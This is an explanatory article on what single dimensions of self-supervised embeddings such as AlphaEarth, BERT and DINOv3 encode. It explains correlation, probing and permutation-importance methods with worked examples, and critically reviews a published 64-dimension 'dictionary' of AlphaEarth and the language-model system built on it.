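# What Individual Dimensions of a Self-Supervised Embedding Encode

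## What it means to say a dimension encodes a variable

A self-supervised model is a neural network that learns from raw data without human labels. It trains by recovering parts of each example that have been hidden or distorted, or by giving matching outputs for different views of the same thing. In the process, it learns to turn each input into a fixed-length list of numbers called an embedding. Similar inputs tend to get similar embeddings, which makes them useful for search, classification and mapping. Someone with a few hundred labelled examples can fit a small model to the embeddings instead of training a large network from scratch.

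Each number in the list is one dimension of the embedding, and it has no name. To find out what dimension 17 stands for, a researcher usually compares it with an external variable, which is one measured outside the model, such as rainfall or a word's part of speech. If the two vary together, the researcher writes that dimension 17 "encodes" rainfall. That claim can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another.

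### An image, a text and a patch of land

DINOv3, an image model from Meta, illustrates how self-supervised embeddings are trained. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) took ten crops from each training image, two large and eight small, and trained the network to produce matching outputs for crops of the same image. A second objective trains the network to predict its own representation of hidden patches. One part of the training set contained 1.689 billion images, selected from a pool of about 17 billion. The largest version represents an image with 4,096 numbers.

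The classic example for text is BERT, a Google language model. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) hid 15% of the word pieces in each passage and trained the network to predict them from the words on both sides. The smaller of the model's two main versions represents every word piece with 768 numbers. For most current text-embedding models, developers train a pretrained language model further on pairs of texts, pulling the vectors of related texts together and pushing those of unrelated texts apart (*Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, 2026).

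AlphaEarth Foundations, from Google DeepMind (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025), does something similar for land. The model, trained on more than 3 billion image frames, takes in optical and radar images of a place and outputs 64 numbers for each 10-metre square, summarising a period such as a year. During training, small decoder networks reconstruct a range of measurements from those 64 numbers, and the reconstruction error is the main term of the training loss, with a weight of 1.0. Three other terms spread the vectors evenly over the available space (0.05), keep a vector stable when some input images are missing (0.02) and align it with text about the place (0.001).

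Every AlphaEarth vector has length 1, so the squares of its 64 values add up to 1 and a typical value is about 0.125 in size. *From Foundation Embeddings to Cropland Maps* (2026) reports values from roughly −0.51 to 0.48 in its map tiles.

AlphaEarth's decoders reconstruct measurements that include monthly rainfall, air temperature, elevation and, for the United States, a land-cover map, none of which is an input. AlphaEarth is therefore self-supervised only in a loose sense. Its designers trained it to make rainfall recoverable from the embedding, so we should expect to find rainfall information there. But the decoders read all 64 numbers at once, and nothing in the loss reserves a dimension for rainfall. *Mapping Tomato Cropping Systems in California Using AlphaEarth Geospatial Embeddings* (2026) accordingly treats the 64 bands, A00 to A63, as coordinates to read together and not as separate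 physical measurements.

### Four claims in one sentence

Suppose an analyst reports that A17 encodes rainfall. The analyst could mean any of these:

- *Association*: A17 varies with rainfall, so that knowing A17 and nothing else improves a guess at the rainfall.
- *Use by the probe*: a probe is a simple model that a researcher trains to predict an external variable from the embedding. The claim is that this probe relies on A17 for its predictions.
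- *Unique contribution*: A17 carries something about rainfall that the other 63 dimensions lack.
- *Use by the model*: the network's own computation depends on A17, for instance when its decoders rebuild rainfall.

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) gives two toy cases that show how much association and unique contribution can differ. In the first, the target equals the first input, and the second input is the first plus a little noise. The second input is strongly associated with the target but adds no information once the first is known. In the other case, two inputs are independent coin flips, and the target is 1 when the flips differ and 0 when they match. Neither flip alone helps predict the target, but together they determine it, so an analyst who screened dimensions one at a time would discard both.

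A successful probe is even weaker evidence that the model uses the variable, because the researcher trains the probe separately, on frozen vectors, and it is not part of the original network. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews experiments that tried to test use by changing a language model's internal vectors and observing its behaviour, with mixed results. Giulianelli and colleagues shifted the vectors in the direction suggested by a probe for grammatical number, and the model improved on sentences that test subject-verb agreement. Elazar and colleagues instead erased properties such as part of speech from the vectors, and found that removing a property that a probe reads easily can do little harm to the model's performance. A successful probe is therefore a reason to run an intervention, but it can't replace one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) likewise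 recommends using probing to generate hypotheses, which causal experiments then have to confirm.

For a unit in the middle of BERT, "use by the model" has a clear meaning, because later layers take the unit's activation as input. An AlphaEarth dimension is part of the model's output, where the decoders and the other training objectives use it. An analyst who has only the published vectors therefore cannot test whether the model uses a dimension, however good the rainfall data.

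### Rank correlation

The most common measure of association in this work is Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ. The analyst replaces each value by its rank, smallest first, and asks how well the two sets of ranks agree. With n samples, no ties, and $d_i$ for the difference between the two ranks of sample i,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here are five invented places, with the value of one dimension and the annual rainfall at each.

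| Place | Dimension | Rainfall (mm) | Rank of dimension | Rank of rainfall | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | −0.21 | 450 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | −0.08 | 300 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| R | 0.02 | 800 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| S | 0.11 | 2,400 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| T | 0.30 | 1,300 | 5 | 4 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 4, so ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Doubling the rainfall at S would not change ρ, because S would still rank fifth. The method is useful because the relation can be curved, provided it keeps going in one direction. A ρ of +1 means that the two quantities always rise together, and −1 means that one always falls as the other rises. With a million pixels, even a ρ of 0.01 can be statistically significant, so the size of ρ matters more than its p-value.

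The trouble starts when the relation turns around. Imagine a dimension that is −0.2 over desert, −0.1 over dry grassland, 0 over dense forest, 0.1 over patchy snow and 0.2 over full snow cover. Let the share of sunlight that the ground reflects be 45%, 25%, 10%, 25% and 45%. Anyone who knows the dimension knows the brightness exactly. Yet the brightness ranks are 4.5, 2.5, 1, 2.5 and 4.5 (tied values share the average of their ranks), and the fall on the left cancels the rise on the right, so ρ is 0. (The shortcut formula assumes no ties and would give 0.05. With ties, the analyst has to compute the ordinary correlation of the ranks.)

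Chatterjee (2019), in *A new coefficient of correlation*, likewise criticizes all the classical coefficients for doing badly on relations that change direction, even in data without noise. Chatterjee's replacement is 0 only when the two quantities are independent, and 1 only when one is a function of the other. A low ρ is therefore weak evidence that a dimension is unrelated to a variable. Plotting the points would often show whether the two are related.

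### Trees, forests and two kinds of importance

In satellite work, the probe is very often a random forest, which is made of many decision trees. A decision tree is a set of nested yes-or-no questions, such as "is A17 above 0.065?". Each question splits the samples into two groups, and each group can be split again on another dimension. The final groups are called leaves. The tree's prediction for a new sample is the average value of the variable among the training samples in the same leaf.

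The training procedure picks the question that most reduces the spread within the groups. The five places above, for example, have a mean rainfall of 1,050 mm, and their squared distances from that mean add up to 2,870,000. Cutting between R and S makes one group of P, Q and R, with a mean of 517 mm, and another of S and T, with a mean of 1,850 mm. The squared distances from these group means add up to about 737,000, the lowest total for any single cut.

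A single deep decision tree tends to fit noise in its training data. A random forest reduces this problem by averaging hundreds of trees. Each tree is trained on a random sample of the data and considers only a random subset of the dimensions at each split, so the trees make different mistakes. A person can read one small tree but not hundreds of deep ones, so analysts use importance scores to interpret the forest.

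Impurity importance is calculated during training. The cut above reduced the squared error by about 2,133,000, and the procedure adds that amount to the total for the dimension it split on. A dimension's score is its total over all splits and trees, usually rescaled so that the scores of all dimensions sum to 1. For categories such as forest or cropland, the spread measure is typically Gini impurity, which is 1 minus the sum of the squared class shares and is zero when a group contains a single class.

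The score requires no extra computation, but it describes how the forest fitted its training data, including any chance patterns. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, also note a bias towards inputs with more possible split points. That bias should matter less among the dimensions of one embedding, which share a numerical format, than in a table that mixes continuous and yes-or-no variables.

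Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced along with random forests in 2001, tests the finished probe instead. The procedure is:

1. Train the probe, then measure its mean loss (for example, its mean squared error) on samples that it did not train on.
2. Shuffle the values of one dimension among those samples and leave every other column alone.
3. Run the same probe on the shuffled data, without retraining, and measure the mean loss again.
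4. Subtract the old loss from the new one, then repeat with fresh shuffles and average.

In symbols, with f for the probe, L for the loss, $y_i$ for the true value and $x_i^{\pi,j}$ for sample i after the shuffling of dimension j,

$$\mathrm{PI}_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)$$

The one-cut tree can serve as a miniature probe if we ignore that it trained on these same five places. Its mean squared error is about 147,000, a typical error of 384 mm. If a shuffle swaps the dimension values of P and S, the tree predicts 1,850 mm for dry P and 517 mm for wet S, and the mean squared error rises to about 1,187,000. The importance for this one shuffle is the increase, 1,040,000. Most readers find squared millimetres hard to interpret, so papers often report the loss in accuracy, or only the ranking of the dimensions.

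The probe must be scored on samples it was not fitted to, because otherwise pure noise can look important. Suppose the dimension held five random numbers. A tree that kept splitting until every place had its own leaf would reproduce all five rainfall figures perfectly, and shuffling the dimension would ruin those predictions. On new places, the same tree would predict equally badly, on average, before and after the shuffle, so the score would be close to zero.

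Breiman's own version needs no separate test set, because each tree's random draw leaves out roughly a third of the training samples, and the method scores each sample using only the trees that never trained on it. Map data need more care, because a pixel next to a training pixel is nearly the same as one the model has already seen. For this reason, Brown and colleagues kept the sample points in their evaluation data at least 1.28 km apart.

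A positive score shows that this forest relied on this dimension. Another forest, trained on another sample, might rely on other dimensions. In *xplainfi*, Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026) distinguish an input's importance to one fitted model from its importance to the training method in general, which an analyst can estimate only by refitting many times. They also warn that scoring many inputs at once creates a multiple-testing problem, so among 64 dimensions, a few will look important by chance.

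The score also doesn't establish a dimension's unique contribution, and it is hard to interpret when several dimensions carry the same information. Two other methods aim to measure unique contribution directly. Conditional importance replaces a dimension's values with random ones that are plausible given the other dimensions, which removes only the information the other dimensions lack. A simpler method is to retrain the probe without the dimension and compare losses. For AlphaEarth, this requires 64 additional training runs per variable, one for each dimension.

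### Linear probes and R²

The plainest probe is linear. It multiplies each dimension by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant:

$$\hat{y} = b + w_1 e_1 + w_2 e_2 + \dots + w_{64} e_{64}$$

Training the probe means choosing the weights that minimize the squared errors. These weights define a direction in the embedding, which is a weighted combination of its dimensions. If only one weight is nonzero, the direction is a single dimension. To predict a category, the probe computes one weighted sum per class and picks the class with the largest sum. Siméoni and colleagues trained a linear probe on DINOv3 embeddings of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and it reached 87.2% accuracy with embeddings from a shortened training run.

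For quantities such as rainfall, the usual score is R², the share of the variation that the probe accounts for:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $\bar{y}$ is the mean of the true values. The one-cut tree has an R² of 1 − 737,000/2,870,000, or about 0.74, on its own training places. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that always answers with the mean scores 0.

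On held-out data, R² falls below zero when a probe predicts worse than the mean would. When Brown and colleagues tested evapotranspiration, the water that land loses to the air, simple probes on most of the rival representations scored below zero, while AlphaEarth reached 0.58. That is good evidence about AlphaEarth's 64 numbers jointly, but it doesn't show whether the information is in one of them or spread across all of them.

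Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be. A very flexible probe may work out the answer itself, so its success may reflect the probe more than the embedding. Belinkov describes a check by Hewitt and Liang, which trains the same probe on random labels assigned to word types and subtracts that score from the score on the real labels. The difference tended to be large for linear probes but often not for more complex ones. Pimentel and colleagues argue instead that an analyst who wants to estimate how much information is present should use the strongest probe available. Both positions seem reasonable, since the first concerns how easy the information is to extract and the second concerns whether it is there.

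### Which method bears on which claim

Any probe in the table is assumed to be scored on held-out data. Ablation, which means removing or neutralising a dimension, appears twice because its result means something different depending on whether the researcher alters the probe's input or the network itself.

| Method | Claim about a single dimension that it can bear on |
|---|---|
| Spearman's ρ | Association, if the relation keeps one direction |
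| R² of a probe that reads only that dimension | Association, including U-shapes if the probe is not linear |
| R² of a probe that reads all dimensions | None of the four; it concerns the embedding as a whole |
| Impurity importance | Use by the probe, as fitted to its training data |
| Permutation importance | Use by the probe |
| Conditional importance, or ablation with a retrained probe | Unique contribution |
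| Ablation or another intervention inside the network | Use by the model |

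## A dictionary of 64 satellite-embedding dimensions

Rahman (2026), in *Physically Interpretable AlphaEarth Foundation Model Embeddings Enable LLM-Based Land Surface Intelligence*, tried to interpret AlphaEarth's 64 dimensions by comparing them with 26 environmental variables across the United States. The resulting "dimension dictionary" lists A57 as annual precipitation, A26 as tree cover and A48 as vegetation greenness.

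Google, which publishes the embeddings, advises users to work with all 64 bands together because they "are not independently interpretable". This advice is not an experimental result, so Rahman's data could in principle show that it is wrong. Some dimensions do correlate strongly and stably with familiar variables, but it is much less clear that those correlations justify naming each dimension.

### AlphaEarth's training data

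Google DeepMind (2025) announced AlphaEarth in July 2025 and released its yearly embeddings as a public dataset. The dataset covers land and shallow coastal water from 2017 to 2024.

Brown and colleagues trained the model on 8.4 million image sequences, each showing a square 1.28 km wide. Together the squares cover about 1.1% of the Earth's land. The inputs are optical, thermal and radar images from the Sentinel and Landsat satellites. The decoders have to reconstruct these images and the climate, elevation and land-cover data described earlier, along with data from a second type of radar, laser measurements of vegetation height, and changes in stored water inferred from gravity. The network never receives a site's coordinates, so any information about the local climate in the embedding has to come from the images.

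Rahman used the public embeddings, which come from a slightly newer version of the model. Google says it trained this version on more than 10.1 million sequences and added a US crop map to the data the model reconstructs.

### Three ways to assign a label

Rahman extracted the embedding for every year from 2017 to 2023 on a grid of points about 2.75 km apart across the contiguous United States. This gave about 1.73 million samples a year and 12.1 million in all. Each sample pairs the embedding's 64 numbers with the 26 variables, which describe terrain, soil, vegetation, reflectivity, temperature, precipitation, hydrology and urban development.

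Three methods then assigned each dimension a main variable:

1. *Rank correlation.* Rahman drew a million samples at random and computed Spearman's ρ for each of the 64 × 26 = 1,664 pairs of a dimension and a variable. A dimension's main variable is the one with the largest |ρ|.
2. *Random forests.* Rahman trained 26 forests, one per variable, on up to 700,000 samples. Every forest reads all 64 dimensions. Permutation importance, computed on 100,000 samples, gives each dimension a score in each forest, and its main variable is the one with the highest score.
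3. *A transformer.* This neural network predicts all 26 variables at once and trained on 5 million samples. Its importance score is based on gradients, which measure how much a prediction changes when one input changes very slightly.

For dimension j and variable v, the gradient score before scaling is

$$G_{jv} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\frac{\partial \hat{y}_{iv}}{\partial e_{ij}}\right|$$

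where $e_{ij}$ is the value of dimension j in sample i and $\hat{y}_{iv}$ is the network's prediction of variable v. Rahman averaged over 200,000 samples and then rescaled the scores separately for each variable.

Like permutation importance, the gradient score measures how much a probe uses a dimension. None of the three methods measures what a dimension contributes beyond the other 63.

### Strong correlations and accurate probes

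Of the 64 dimensions, 62 have an absolute correlation above 0.3 with at least one variable, 34 have one above 0.5, and six have one of about 0.7 or more. The table shows those six, with Rahman's other reported correlations for them. Leaf area index is the area of leaves per unit area of ground. EVI and NDVI are greenness indices calculated from the colours of reflected light. Dew point is the temperature at which moisture in the air condenses, so it is higher where the air is more humid.

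| Dimension | Main variable | ρ | Other reported correlations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A57 | Annual precipitation | +0.78 | Leaf area index +0.76, dew point +0.74, elevation −0.70 |
| A40 | Daytime land-surface temperature | +0.78 | Soil organic carbon −0.78 |
| A26 | Tree cover | −0.74 | |
| A00 | Evapotranspiration | −0.74 | Precipitation −0.65, soil moisture −0.61 |
| A48 | EVI | +0.73 | Leaf area index +0.72, NDVI +0.71 |
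| A50 | Mean air temperature | −0.70 | |

The forests that read all 64 dimensions reached an R² above 0.9 for 12 of the 26 variables, with 0.97 for dew point and mean air temperature and 0.96 for elevation. They did worst on the direction a slope faces (0.30) and the amount of upstream land that drains through a point (0.15). The transformer, which also read all 64 dimensions, beat the forests on every variable and raised the R² for annual precipitation from 0.83 to 0.92. It passed 0.9 for 14 variables, which probably explains why *Characterizing AlphaEarth Embedding Geometry for Agentic Environmental Reasoning* (Rahman, Barrett and Last, 2026) gives 14 instead of 12 when it cites this result.

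To check whether near-identical neighbours were inflating these scores, Rahman divided the country into 2° by 2° blocks, each about 220 km from north to south, and tested the probes on whole blocks held out of training. The transformer's R² fell by only 0.017 on average, and the largest drop was 0.083, for runoff. The forests, which Rahman tested on ten variables, lost 0.009 on average.

This is good evidence that the probes do more than copy nearby points. However, Rahman assigned the blocks to five groups and held out one group at a time, so most held-out blocks still had neighbours in the training data. The test shows that the probes can fill gaps in a map, which is easier than predicting a region unlike any they trained on. It also evaluates all 64 dimensions together. The names in the dictionary come mainly from the correlations, and Rahman did not apply the block test to them.

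Rahman tested whether the correlations were stable over time by computing each dimension's 26 correlations separately for each year and measuring how similar these lists were from year to year. The mean similarity was 0.963, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. A57 scored 0.997, and its correlation with precipitation stayed between about 0.76 and 0.82. Only A63 (0.77) and A06 (0.78) fell below 0.8.

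So the labels don't depend on one year's weather or images. But a correlation that arose from geography alone would be just as stable, because the sample comes from the same country each year. At least nine of the variables (terrain, soil and population density) have the same values every year, and the wet and dry parts of the country stay roughly where they are.

### The methods rarely agree on a name

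Rahman writes in the abstract that the strongest relationships "converge across all three analytical methods", but the results section shows much less agreement. Correlation and the forests give the same main variable for 11 of the 64 dimensions, or 17%. All three methods give the same main variable for none of them.

If two methods each picked one of 26 variables at random for every dimension, they would match on about 2.5 of the 64 dimensions on average, and on 11 or more less than once in ten thousand tries. These estimates are slightly too low, because methods that favour the same variables will match more often. But even if both methods gave half of their labels to the same five variables and spread the rest evenly, they would match on only about 4 dimensions on average. The agreement between correlation and the forests on 11 dimensions is therefore more than chance would produce, although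 the other 53 dimensions get two different names.

The 11 matches include most of the dimensions in the table: A57 with precipitation, A40 with daytime surface temperature, A26 with tree cover, A48 with EVI and A50 with air temperature. Rahman notes that matching dimensions tend to have the strongest correlations. The claim in the abstract is therefore fair for two of the three methods.

The transformer does not confirm the matches between the first two methods. On all 11 dimensions where those methods agree, the transformer's gradients point to some other variable. Random labels would produce about 0.1 three-way matches (64/26²), so finding none is no better than chance. Rahman considers this unsurprising because the methods capture different aspects of the relationship. That may well be right, but then the third method can't also serve as confirmation of the first two.

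Across all 1,664 pairs, the correlation between |ρ| and forest importance is 0.45, so one accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. Some of this mismatch is expected because importance scores behave differently when several dimensions carry the same information.

### Scores from 26 different forests

Another problem is that naming a dimension requires comparing its permutation importance scores across 26 forests that predict different variables. These scores can't be compared directly, because an error in millimetres of rain and an error in degrees have no common unit. Permutation importance works well for ranking the 64 dimensions within one forest, where every score measures a loss in predicting the same variable.

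The usual remedy is to rescale the scores, but the choice of scale can change which variable a dimension is named after. For example, shuffling a hypothetical dimension lowers R² by 0.05 in the air-temperature forest, where the largest drop for any dimension is 0.50. In the upstream-drainage forest, shuffling it lowers R² by only 0.01, but the largest drop is just 0.02. Judged by the raw drop in R², this is a temperature dimension. Dividing each drop by the largest in its forest gives 0.1 for temperature and 0.5 for drainage, which changes the name to drainage. The second name is worse because that forest can barely predict drainage.

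Rahman rescaled the transformer's scores separately for each variable, so they are open to this problem. For the forests, Rahman plots normalized scores without explaining the scaling or whether it affected the choice of names. The pattern of names gives reason to suspect that it did. Correlation assigns 26 dimensions to temperature, while the forests assign 14 to urban development, 12 to hydrology and 12 to terrain. Those groups include several of the variables that the forests predict worst, such as population density (R² of 0.56), night-time lights (0.58) and the two terrain variables at the bottom of the list. Rahman attributes the difference to nonlinear contributions that the forests detect and correlation misses. The two explanations could both be partly true, and publishing the raw losses of R² would help to separate them.

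Even with a consistent scale, the dictionary could confuse readers, because it lists each dimension under the variable that scores highest for it, and another dimension may be more important for that variable. A57 is the most important dimension in the forests that predict NDVI and EVI, and A48 is second, but the dictionary lists A57 under precipitation and A48 under EVI. Someone who looked up "EVI" to find the most useful dimension for greenness would find A48 and miss A57.

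### Smooth maps can correlate by geography alone

Rahman reports that all nonzero correlations were significant at p < 0.001, but at this sample size a |ρ| of little more than 0.003 reaches that level. The calculation also assumes independent samples, and these are not independent. The soil-moisture data, for example, come in cells 11 km wide, so about 16 neighbouring grid points share one value. The same places recur from year to year.

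Removing the duplicates would not solve the problem, because climate and vegetation change gradually across a continent, so nearby places resemble each other. This is called spatial autocorrelation, and it makes large correlations between unrelated maps common.

An extreme case shows how large the effect can be. Suppose two maps of a circular country are both plain slopes, each rising steadily in one direction, and we choose the two directions at random. If the angle between them is θ, the correlation between the maps is exactly cos θ. Its absolute value is above 0.5 when the slopes are within 60° of pointing in the same or opposite directions, which happens two-thirds of the time, and above 0.78 about 43% of the time. Adding more sample points doesn't change this, because there are still only two slopes to compare.

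Real maps have more detail than a simple gradient, so chance correlations between them are smaller. But large-scale gradients matter in the United States, where the east is generally wetter, lower and greener than the interior west. A dimension that varied from east to west for any reason would correlate with all three properties. Brown and colleagues note that maps of the embeddings show broad climatic gradients.

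A spatial null model can estimate how much of a correlation geography alone would produce. For A57 and precipitation, one version works as follows:

1. Measure how quickly the values of A57 become less alike as the distance between two places grows.
2. Generate perhaps 1,000 random maps with the same degree of smoothness, without using any rainfall data.
3. Correlate each random map with the real precipitation map.
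4. Count how many reach a |ρ| of 0.78 or more. That share is the p-value.

Rahman reports no test of this kind. The paper shows maps of six dimensions next to maps of their main variables, and Rahman takes the visible match as confirmation. The maps help show where a correlation comes from, but they present the same data again and can't rule out geographic patterns that match by coincidence. A simple null model also has weaknesses, since it assumes equal smoothness everywhere, while the Rocky Mountains vary far more over short distances than the Great Plains.

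### The best of 26

For each dimension, the dictionary reports the best match among 26 variables. The best correlation rises with the number of variables tried, even if none of them is related to the dimension.

We can roughly estimate the combined effect by assuming that the maps are so smooth that they hold only as much independent information as 25 separate places would, and that the 26 variables are unrelated to the dimensions and to one another. The standard test for a correlation then gives the number of dimensions whose best match would pass each threshold by chance.

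| Size of the best correlation | Dimensions expected by luck | Dimensions in Rahman's results |
|---|---|---|
| Above 0.3 | about 63 | 62 |
| Above 0.5 | about 16 | 34 |
| Above 0.7 | about 0.2 | 6 |

The figure of 25 places is a guess, and the real variables overlap a lot, so there are fewer separate chances of a high correlation by luck. We therefore can't use the table to estimate how many of Rahman's labels are spurious. It does suggest that finding 62 dimensions with correlations above 0.3 is weak evidence, and that a fair share of the labels just above 0.5 could be luck, though the six strongest correlations are much harder to explain that way.

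A small change to the null model would replace this guesswork. In the third step, the analyst would correlate each random map with all 26 variables and keep only the largest correlation. This copies the way the dictionary picks its labels and accounts for the overlap between variables.

### Variables that move together

A57 may well pass that test. This would show that its link with the environment is more than chance, but not that precipitation is the right name for it. Its correlation with leaf area is 0.76, only 0.02 lower than its correlation with precipitation. Rahman attributes the overlap to real physical connections: mountains affect where rain falls, and rain affects how much grows. These connections make A57 hard to name, because a dimension that tracked only leaf area would also correlate with rainfall, as wetter places tend to have more leaves.

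Partial correlation is one way to separate the two. It asks how closely A57 (A) follows precipitation (P) once we allow for leaf area (L):

$$\rho_{AP\cdot L} = \frac{\rho_{AP} - \rho_{AL}\,\rho_{PL}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{AL}^2)(1-\rho_{PL}^2)}}$$

Rahman doesn't report partial correlations, or the correlation between precipitation and leaf area that we would need to calculate them. If that correlation were 0.8, A57 would have a partial correlation of 0.44 with precipitation and 0.36 with leaf area, so calling it the precipitation dimension would leave out a link to leaf area that is nearly as strong. This calculation also controls for only one other variable at a time, and dew point and elevation correlate with A57 almost as strongly.

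The margin is even smaller for A40. Its correlations with daytime surface temperature and soil organic carbon are the same size to two decimal places, so its name depends on the third. Rahman suggests that organic matter decomposes faster in warm places, which would explain why the two variables move in opposite directions. For A48, the choice between EVI, leaf area and NDVI hardly matters, since all three describe green vegetation. "Greenness" would be a safer label than any of them, but no similar term covers rainfall, leaves, humidity and altitude.

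Rahman's figures mislabel two dimensions. A58 and A37 appear as "Temp Range", but according to a footnote, this is an old column name and the data are dew point temperatures.

A label can still suggest hypotheses. In *Harvesting AlphaEarth* (2026), a study of farming applications, A05 was by far the most important dimension for predicting corn yields in US counties, and the researchers could not explain why. Rahman's dictionary links A05 to the year's highest NDVI (ρ = −0.67), so the model may have used it as a measure of how green the crops became. If A05 were simply a measure of peak greenness, we would expect it to matter for soybeans too, since models trained on ordinary satellite and weather data relied on similar inputs for both crops. But the most important dimensions for soybeans were very different.

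### Variables that the model learned to reconstruct

Seven of Rahman's 26 variables closely match AlphaEarth's training targets or can be derived from them: annual precipitation, precipitation in the wettest month, mean air temperature, dew point, elevation, and slope and aspect, which can be calculated from elevation.

Rahman took precipitation and temperature from PRISM, a US climate dataset, while the decoders were trained on ERA5-Land, a global one. But two good maps of the same country's temperature will look much alike, so the R² of 0.97 for air temperature and dew point mostly shows that the training worked.

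Other variables overlap with the data used to train the model. NDVI is a simple formula applied to red and near-infrared light, both of which the model receives. Land-surface temperature is closely related to the thermal band in the Landsat images. The map of paved and built-up surfaces comes from the same US database as the land-cover map that the decoders reconstruct.

Soil acidity looks like a more independent test, since it is not a target and satellites can't measure it directly. The forest for soil pH reached an R² of 0.95, but the soil maps Rahman used are machine-learning predictions made partly from satellite images, terrain and climate. Some of that score may reflect one satellite-based model predicting the output of another. Measurements from soil samples would be a better test.

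None of this makes the correlations wrong, but it does mean that the high R² values add little support to the dictionary.

### From the dictionary to a language model

Rahman built the dictionary for a system that answers questions such as "What is the flood risk for this town?" The software converts the place name to coordinates and retrieves the nearest embedding, along with the values of the 26 variables there. It then looks up every dimension with a |ρ| above 0.5 and attaches the matching interpretation, for instance interpreting a high value of A57 as a sign of a wet climate. Finally, it finds the ten places with the most similar embeddings and passes everything to a language model, which writes the answer.

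The cutoff of 0.5 admits 34 dimensions. Since correlation and the forests agree on only 11 dimensions in total, the language model receives at least 23 of the 34 with names that the forests don't support. The dictionary records which dimensions the methods agree on, so a stricter filter would have been easy to apply.

Rahman tested the system on 360 questions, with four language models taking turns writing questions, answering them and grading the answers. The average grade was 3.74 out of 5. This is weak evidence that the labels are right. The model answering a question receives the actual rainfall in millimetres, so it doesn't need to infer a wet climate from A57. The grading instructions also define scientific accuracy partly as agreement with the dictionary's own relationships, so an answer could earn a good grade for repeating a wrong label.

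A fairer test would run the same system with and without the dictionary, or with the labels shuffled among the dimensions. The follow-up by Rahman and colleagues compares a later version of the system with a language model alone, and the averages were 3.79 and 3.03. But the language model had neither the retrieved data nor the dictionary, so we can't tell how much the labels contributed. Rahman and colleagues also caution that calling A59 a temperature dimension does not mean that A59 alone encodes temperature. Their system still has a tool for looking up the physical meaning of each dimension.

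Rahman (2026), in *Mini-JEPA Foundation Model Fleet Enables Agentic Hydrologic Intelligence*, later applied the method to other embeddings, training five small models on different kinds of satellite and map data and making a dictionary for each. A language model uses the five dictionaries to choose which models to consult, and it picked the expected ones for every question in a test set. It also uses a short description of each sensor and a table of each model's R² scores, which might have been enough to make the same choices without the dictionaries.

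*Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings* (2026), a study of farmland from November, starts with the same kind of rank correlations but treats them only as statistical associations. Because a correlation can't show whether a variable is spread over several dimensions, the researchers then trained linear and random-forest probes on the whole embedding.

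## Permutation importance when inputs are redundant

In Rahman's study, rank correlation and random forests gave the same name to only 11 of AlphaEarth's 64 dimensions. The two methods would often disagree even if both worked as intended, because they respond differently to redundancy, where several dimensions, or combinations of them, supply the same information. If two dimensions both track rainfall, each correlates with rainfall as strongly as it would alone. But a probe can rely partly on each, which lowers the permutation importance of both. Permutation importance can also be high for a dimension that doesn't correlate with rainfall.

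### One signal in several copies

The effect is easiest to calculate for a linear probe trained by least squares. Take one input x with weight β. Shuffling gives each sample the value x′ of a random sample, which changes the prediction by β(x′ − x). The probe's original errors are uncorrelated with x, so the mean squared error rises by the average of β²(x′ − x)². The average squared difference between two random draws is twice the variance, which gives

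$$\mathrm{PI} = 2\beta^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x)$$

Hooker and Mentch prove that this holds on the training data for any linear model fitted by least squares, and it should be nearly right on a large test set. The formula does not contain x's correlation with the other inputs, so redundancy changes the score only by changing the weight.

Now let x be identical to the target, with a variance of 1. If x is the only input, its weight is 1 and its score is 2. If the embedding holds k identical copies of x, the probe can give each a weight of 1/k and make the same predictions. Each copy then scores 2/k².

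| Copies | Weight of each | Score of each | Sum of the scores | ρ of each with the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.03 | 0.25 | 1 |

With eight copies of the variable, an analyst would see eight scores near zero and might conclude that the embedding barely contains it, although the probe predicts it perfectly. Adding the scores doesn't recover the lost importance, because the sum also shrinks.

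The even split is one of many equally good fits, because any weights that sum to 1 give the same predictions. Weights of 3 and −2 on two copies, for example, would give scores of 18 and 8. Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, gives the even split. The lasso, which pushes weights towards zero, tends to keep one input from a correlated group, more or less at random, and discard the rest. Two analysts with the same embedding could therefore report very different scores without either making a mistake.

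Real dimensions are rarely exact copies. Gregorutti, Michel and Saint-Pierre (2013), in *Correlation and variable importance in random forests*, derive the score for partial copies, assuming normally distributed data. Suppose k inputs each have a variance of 1, a correlation of c with one another and a covariance of τ with the target. Each input then scores

$$\mathrm{PI} = 2\left(\frac{\tau}{1-c+kc}\right)^2$$

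With c = 0.5 and τ = 0.7, the formula gives each input an importance of 0.44 when there are two inputs and 0.001 when there are 62. Gregorutti and colleagues trained random forests of 1,000 trees on simulated data of this kind and found that the importance scores followed the formula, so dilution is not limited to linear probes.

Redundancy can also reverse a ranking. In another example from Gregorutti and colleagues, two inputs each have a covariance of 0.7 with the target and a correlation of 0.9 with each other, while four independent inputs each have a covariance of 0.6 with the target. By the formula, the two stronger inputs score 0.27 each and the four weaker ones score 0.72 each. If we remove one of the pair and refit, the other's score rises to 0.98 and it ranks first. Gregorutti and colleagues therefore recommend recalculating the scores after every removal. This works well for choosing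 a short list of useful inputs. It helps less with assigning labels, because chance variation in the sample decides which of the pair is removed, and the label would fit the removed input just as well.

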